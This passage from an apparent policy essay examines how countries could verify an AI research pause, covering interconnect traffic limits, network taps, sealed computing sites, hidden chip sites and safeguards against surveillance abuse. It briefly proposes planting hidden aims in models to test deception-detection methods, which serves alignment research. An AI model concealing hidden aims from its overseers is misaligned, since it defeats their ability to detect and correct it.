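### Limiting declared chips to inference

A country that had stopped training new models could keep most of its chips running existing ones if it could show its rivals that the chips were doing nothing else. Training and inference produce different network traffic. To train a large model, developers spread the work over many machines, which must constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. Machines that answer customers' questions mostly exchange text with the outside world and send each other little data.

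Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured how much data training and inference sent between two connected machines with two chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte a second, and inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second, or 100,000 times less. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore did not affect inference but made training impractically slow. At that speed, one round of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 15 days to send, while a round of normal training takes about ten seconds.

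They also tried a training method designed to reduce communication. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

The monitoring software took only a couple of person-weeks to deploy, so it is an easy first step for a company that wants to build trust. It is nearly worthless against a rival state, which would run the software on its own machines and could fake the readings. A communication limit built into hardware that inspectors guard would be much stronger. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin haven't tested whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running a model and scoring its answers and so may need far less communication than pretraining.

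Limits on traffic between machines also can't prevent small experiments inside one machine or rack. Inspectors would therefore want to combine several methods. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers which ones a government could implement securely with a year's notice:

| Method | What it does | Ready in a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fast cables between racks | Leaves only slower connections, which are enough for text | Yes |
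| Limit the data rate | A device on each cable blocks heavy traffic | Yes |
| Rerun a sample of answers | Confirms that the declared model produced them | Probably |
| Wipe the chips' memory regularly | Removes anything except the approved model | Perhaps not, because the wipe has to cover more than 99.99 percent of memory |
| Account for the chips' capacity | Confirms that declared work uses nearly all of it | Probably, though nobody has demonstrated a robust version |

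*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is less optimistic about doing all this on short notice than its author later became. By then, the author expected prototypes of some of the methods within months.

### Network taps and trusted computing sites

Traffic limits reveal how much data moves between chips but nothing about what it contains. To find out whether an approved model is doing banned research, inspectors need some way to check the content without reading a rival's secrets. Cankaya's design does this in five steps:

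1. Devices called network taps watch the cables of a data centre and compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random and ask the owner for the matching data.
4. The owner feeds the data into a sealed computing site, which checks that it matches the hashes and reruns the work.
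5. The site reports only what both countries agreed it could report, for example that an approved model did permitted work.

Random checks are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If inspectors rerun one job in a thousand and a country has run 5,000 banned jobs, the inspectors have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. If the country has run only 100, the chance is under 10 percent.

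The countries also have to trust the sealed site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, proposes a neutral data centre that the countries build, maintain and guard together. Cankaya would keep confidential data inside the monitored facility and avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Each country would use its own simple devices to repeat the important calculations and compare the results, because it can't rule out a hidden flaw in a rival's chip.

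Sealing a building perfectly against leaks is probably impossible, but MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that a very slow leak is tolerable. Sealing protects models much better than it protects ideas. At one kilobit a second, a spy would need about 250 years to steal a one-terabyte model, but less than three minutes to steal a 20-kilobyte description of a new training method.

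*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including network taps. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself when a country uses thousands of chips for months. The layers have different weaknesses, so a country that evades one may still be caught by another.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
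|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Several years for new features to reach enough chips | A supplier could hide a flaw that nobody can find |
| Network taps | Perhaps months to build and install, if governments made a serious effort | Inspectors can't yet reliably confirm from the traffic that only declared work took place |
| Sensors, for example of power use | Needs new sensors and trusted computers to analyse the readings | Cheats might disguise their work to match |
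| Whistleblowers | Available now | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Available now | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | In use already | Hard for third parties to check |

The estimates for chips and taps come from Harack and colleagues. They judge that nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules about data centre computations today, but that countries could after five years of serious effort. Some of the technology this would require already exists, including chips with "confidential computing", which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result.

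Costs are even less certain. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has built a full system, but Cankaya aims to keep its cost below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 percent. For a data centre with $1 billion of equipment, that would be less than $100 million, and ideally less than $10 million. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that experts' estimates for verification built into hardware ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years to impossible.

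The checks will also produce false alarms. If inspectors rerun a million jobs a day and one honest job in 100,000 fails to match because of a technical fault, they will get ten false alarms a day. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every alarm as a violation, but a cheat can blame a technical fault if they dismiss them all. Cankaya, who cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons, wants the countries to agree beforehand on steps for investigating an alarm, each revealing more than the last, until they know the cause.

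### Looking for methods that should not exist

A government with a small secret data centre would probably still want to use its large declared ones. It might discover a better training method in secret, then use it in the declared centres, where it has the most chips. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors, or an AI system working for them, check the code of large training runs for new methods. A method that nobody is known to have developed would suggest secret research.

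Suppose a covert project with 10,000 chips finds a method that makes training four times as efficient. For the project, this is equivalent to adding 30,000 chips. If the government could also use the method on a million declared chips, that would be equivalent to adding another three million. Reviewing the declared runs prevents most of that gain, even if nobody finds the covert project.

Plan A would make this review easier because all permitted research would be public, so inspectors could compare the code with the public record. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they could compare it with the list of approved methods. The comparison wouldn't be automatic, since honest engineers constantly make small changes to their code. Better training data is harder to recognise than a new algorithm, and the review wouldn't detect a model that the government trains entirely on secret chips.

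### How little computing power a secret project needs

The hardest problem for any agreement that restricts research is that much useful research needs very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. A limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them.

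The transformer was one of the advances that took the least compute to develop. Its inventors used eight much older chips that were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about an hour and a half.

The draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and about half of Barnett's innovations needed no more hardware than that. Traffic limits on declared chips wouldn't help much either, because one modern inference rack may contain 72 chips, nine times as many as those innovations needed.

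Barnett's figures could be too low or too high as estimates of the compute an innovation requires. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at larger scale, so developing an innovation usually took more compute than the figures show. But researchers had little reason to save compute, and would probably have managed with less if the law had required it. The study also covers only pretraining methods that companies disclosed.

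The computing power behind new innovations has been growing. Barnett estimates that the hardware roughly doubled each year, and that by 2028 a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s. That would make secret research more expensive, but not necessarily visible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined what observers could see at different sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
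|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A large cooling plant on a fairly small building, which satellites can usually find |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At perfect efficiency, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 11 days, and 10,000 would take about 16 weeks. Most of Anthropic's recent frontier models needed no more than 10^26 operations, so a well-hidden site could do much more than small experiments. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on one study with public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Other researchers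 have begun to ask whether states could hide chips under the sea (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026)).

Inspectors could count chips instead of searching for buildings. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss 1.5 percent. The earlier estimates for Plan A assumed that training efficiency improves threefold a year and that about 67 percent of this progress leaks, so a covert project's efficiency roughly doubles each year. On those assumptions, a project with 5 percent of the chips would take about 4 years to catch up with what the whole world could train at the start, and a project with 1.5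 percent would take about 6 years.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that a large remainder is possible. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, intelligence agencies have counted hidden assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of about 15 percent. Epoch AI found that by the end of 2025, allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing power that China was estimated to have bought legally or made itself. Courts haven't confirmed most of these cases, some of the chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has probably gone unnoticed.

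The smuggling occurred under export controls that China had no wish to enforce. Under an agreement that both governments wanted to keep, they could track new chips from the factory onwards. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the special memory those processors need, so tracking new chips is much more promising than finding old ones. The number of hidden chips should stop growing once tracking begins, which is a good reason to start long before there is an agreement to enforce.

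### Few human researchers and many artificial ones

Many ideas that work in small AI models fail in large ones, so a covert project would eventually need bigger and more visible tests. It would also need talented people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, few enough that intelligence agencies could notice if many of the best disappeared into a secret programme.

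Scher also expects a legal ban to discourage most people, because they would risk prison and investors would leave. The paper's informal estimate is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That seems plausible for companies and universities, but much less so for a government running a secret project itself, since it wouldn't prosecute its own researchers and could fund all the work.

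AI that can do AI research weakens most of these reasons for optimism. A government could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allowed, without the risk of human researchers defecting, confiding in a spouse or being noticed when they leave a university. Scher notes that once AI can do the whole job, secret research needs only chips. The government would still need to test ideas at scale, although capable AI researchers might learn more from each small experiment.

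Timing therefore matters a lot. If an agreement began before AI could do most research, a covert project would need both hidden people and hidden chips, and inspectors could look for either. A later agreement would also have to keep the most capable models away from covert projects, and model weights are easier to hide than people or chips. Scher doubts that companies' current security would stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

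### What arms control can and cannot teach

Arms control inspectors have solved parts of this problem before. Treaties from SALT I to New START allowed the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to monitor each other with satellites and other technical means, and forbade them to interfere with this monitoring. Better ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that inspectors could similarly visit data centres to count chips and install cameras, and could start almost immediately.

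The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the closer model, because many chemicals, like chips, have both peaceful and banned uses. It lets inspectors interview staff, and any member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member can't refuse. Scher would adapt this for suspected AI research. But no country has ever demanded such an inspection, which suggests that governments find it politically risky to accuse each other on uncertain evidence. Routine random visits might work better for an AI agreement, because no country would have to accuse another to start one.

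An inspector can learn most of what matters about a missile by counting it, but not about a chip, which can answer customers' questions in the morning and run a banned experiment in the afternoon. Inspectors therefore have to check how chips are used as well as count them. Countries can also destroy missiles and chemical stocks, but they can't be sure that nobody has kept a copy of an algorithm.

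Cheating also takes fewer chips over time. At recent rates of progress, the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by two thirds every year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four. Satellites could find a site with 100,000 chips, but a site with 1,000 would look like a hospital. Slower research would delay this, so an agreement that counts chips is easier to verify if it also restricts or slows research.

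### Surveillance and repression

Governments would have to watch researchers as well as machines to make secret research harder. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software, secured offices, lie detectors and reviews of papers before publication. A government that already represses its critics could use an AI agreement as an excuse to question or silence them.

Screening researchers with lie detectors could harm many innocent people. Suppose a country tests 10,000 researchers, of whom 20 work on a secret project. A detector that catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people would flag 16 of the 20, along with 998 innocent researchers. Real detectors may be less accurate, since scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. In a country without independent courts, an accusation could ruin someone's life even if officials meant it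 only to prompt further investigation.

As protections, Baker and colleagues propose limiting the checks to large-scale computing, using technology that keeps the data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, so that no single government could switch off another's data centres. Checking only large-scale computing would miss the smallest experiments, but that seems acceptable in most cases. Monitoring everyone with eight chips would be extremely intrusive, and a government determined to hide them would probably succeed anyway.

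Scher considers whistleblower channels among the least invasive methods and the easiest to set up. Surveillance of human researchers could also become less necessary as AI agents do more of the work on declared chips.

### Showing that safety research took its place

A country could pass all of these checks without doing any safety research. If it stopped capability research and used all the freed chips to serve customers, its rivals would find no violation. None of Scher's 28 mechanisms is meant to show that safety research has happened. The policies in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared aren't meant to show this either. They are about finding chips, tracking them and controlling their use.

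Researchers have probably neglected this question because rivals care about it less. A secret capability project could give one country a decisive advantage, while a country that fails to do safety research only contributes less to solving a shared problem. But if each country leaves alignment to the other, both may accomplish little in the time they have gained.

In one respect, it is easier for a country to prove that it did safety research than to prove that it stopped capability research, because it only has to produce the research rather than account for every chip, including any that its rivals suspect it of hiding. Network taps could confirm that a declared experiment ran on a given number of chips, and rivals could repeat published experiments to check the results.

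These checks wouldn't show that the work was useful, since a government could meet a quota by running the same experiment 10,000 times. Testing results would be better. For example, one country could plant hidden aims in a set of models and see how many the other country's methods find. That would work for methods that detect deception, but there is no comparable test for early theoretical work.

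Countries could avoid much of the verification problem by doing safety research together. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared goal, since everyone can see what the others contribute. If the United States and China each sent 5,000 chips and 100 researchers to a joint laboratory, neither would need to inspect the other's safety programme to know that the joint work was happening. Each would still need to check that the other's contribution added to its existing safety work, because a government could send the safety researchers it already had and close their laboratory at home.

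*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that joint safety research might advance capability, help one rival more than the other or expose secrets. It finds that research on verification itself and on shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. The Joint Verification Experiment is a good precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements while still rivals. A joint laboratory could begin by building and attacking the network taps that a larger agreement would need.

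Joint alignment research on the newest models would be much harder to arrange, because each country would have to show the other the systems it most wants to protect. The laboratory could use older models or ones that anyone can download, but what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones, which is also Amodei's objection to an early pause.
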